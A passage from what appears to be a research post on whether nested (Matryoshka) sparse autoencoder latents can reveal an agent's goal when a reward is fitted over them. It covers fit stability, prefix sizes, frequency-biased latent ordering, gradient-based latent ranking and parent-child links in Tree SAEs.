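Some of the early latents aren't broad concepts. Latents 44 and 71, both among the most widely used, fire on the first token of a sentence, so their average activation over the sentence reflects its length in tokens. Lepori and colleagues also acknowledge that a voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so broad features might fit best simply because the measurement is coarse.

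Fits to individual voxels were not very stable. When the researchers split the sentences into two halves and repeated the analysis for voxels tuned to abstract or concrete meanings, 11 of the 15 most used latents were the same in both halves. For a single voxel, the latents selected in both halves were on average only 24% (abstract) or 19% (concrete) of those selected in either. Studying one agent is more like fitting a single voxel than looking for the most used latents across many, so an investigator would be wise to repeat the fit on separate halves of the trajectories.

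One study describes people's choices and the other their brain activity, so neither concerns an agent's goal. The brain study is still useful because a reward fitted over a large nested dictionary from a few hundred trajectories would face the same imbalance between common and rare latents.

### What nesting leaves arbitrary

Researchers choose the prefix sizes, and their choices vary widely. The post that released the SAE used in the brain study, *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, explains that two of its prefixes are deliberately much narrower than the activations. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026) used ten prefixes, from 5 to 50 latents in steps of five, for product vectors with 20 coordinates. If no prefix is the right size to encourage a latent for red gems in general, an agent that wants red gems may get one of the awkward descriptions above.

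An investigator who fits the reward over a small prefix might also miss the agent's goal because of how the latents are ordered. The loss in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* adds up reconstruction errors, so latents that explain more of the activations come earlier. If a latent contributes a component of length $s$ on a fraction $f$ of inputs, it removes an average squared error of about $f s^2$. A latent for a wall texture found in half of all states would therefore come long before an equally strong latent for a treasure found in one state out of 1,000, even if the treasure is all the agent wants.

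This effect of frequency appears in recommender systems. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a Matryoshka SAE with four equal levels. On music data from Last.FM, early latents responded to large audiences, such as mainstream metal listeners, and later ones to niches such as Nordic melodic death metal. The order reflected popularity as well as breadth of meaning. On film ratings from MovieLens, nesting made little difference, perhaps because the genres are less hierarchical.

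Martin-Linares and Ling rank latents by their effect on the language model instead. They multiply a latent's activity $z_i$ by the slope of the model's prediction loss $L$ along its decoder direction,

$$\big|\, z_i \; d_i \cdot \nabla_x L \,\big| ,$$

which estimates how much the latent matters to the prediction. They keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total score, fix those latents' encoder directions, retrain everything else and repeat. After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents had survived both of the last two selections. When the researchers fixed the same number of random directions instead, the SAE almost stopped using them, so the surviving latents do seem to be useful.

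For an agent, the investigator could replace the prediction loss with the log probability of the chosen action. Latents that affect behaviour would then rank above those that only represent scenery, but the latent for a landmark the agent steers by would also score highly, even if the agent doesn't want the landmark. Rare latents would still be at a disadvantage. Martin-Linares and Ling summarise each latent by the 99th percentile of its scores, which is zero for any latent active on fewer than 1% of tokens, and in each round they consider only the latents in the smallest reconstruction. The treasure latent would probably score zero and be missing from that reconstruction.

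Finally, the prefixes don't record which child belongs to which parent. Ridge and L1 fits use only the latents' activity, but a tree penalty needs these links, and so does anyone who wants to read a weight as an exception to "gem". Inferring the links from which latents fire together can produce many false ones. Cao and colleagues describe a latent that fires on about 20% of tokens and has no apparent meaning. Most of the interpretable latents they examined were active only when it was, so it qualified as the parent of nearly all of them. A tree penalty using such links could group gems and doors under one parent and pull their weights towards each other.

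Explicit links between parent and child features reduce this risk. In Tree SAEs, children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time on average, which suggests that they cover different cases, as the gem colours do. But these links come from reconstructing text, so before merging two siblings' weights, an investigator should check that the agent will go equally far for what each sibling represents.
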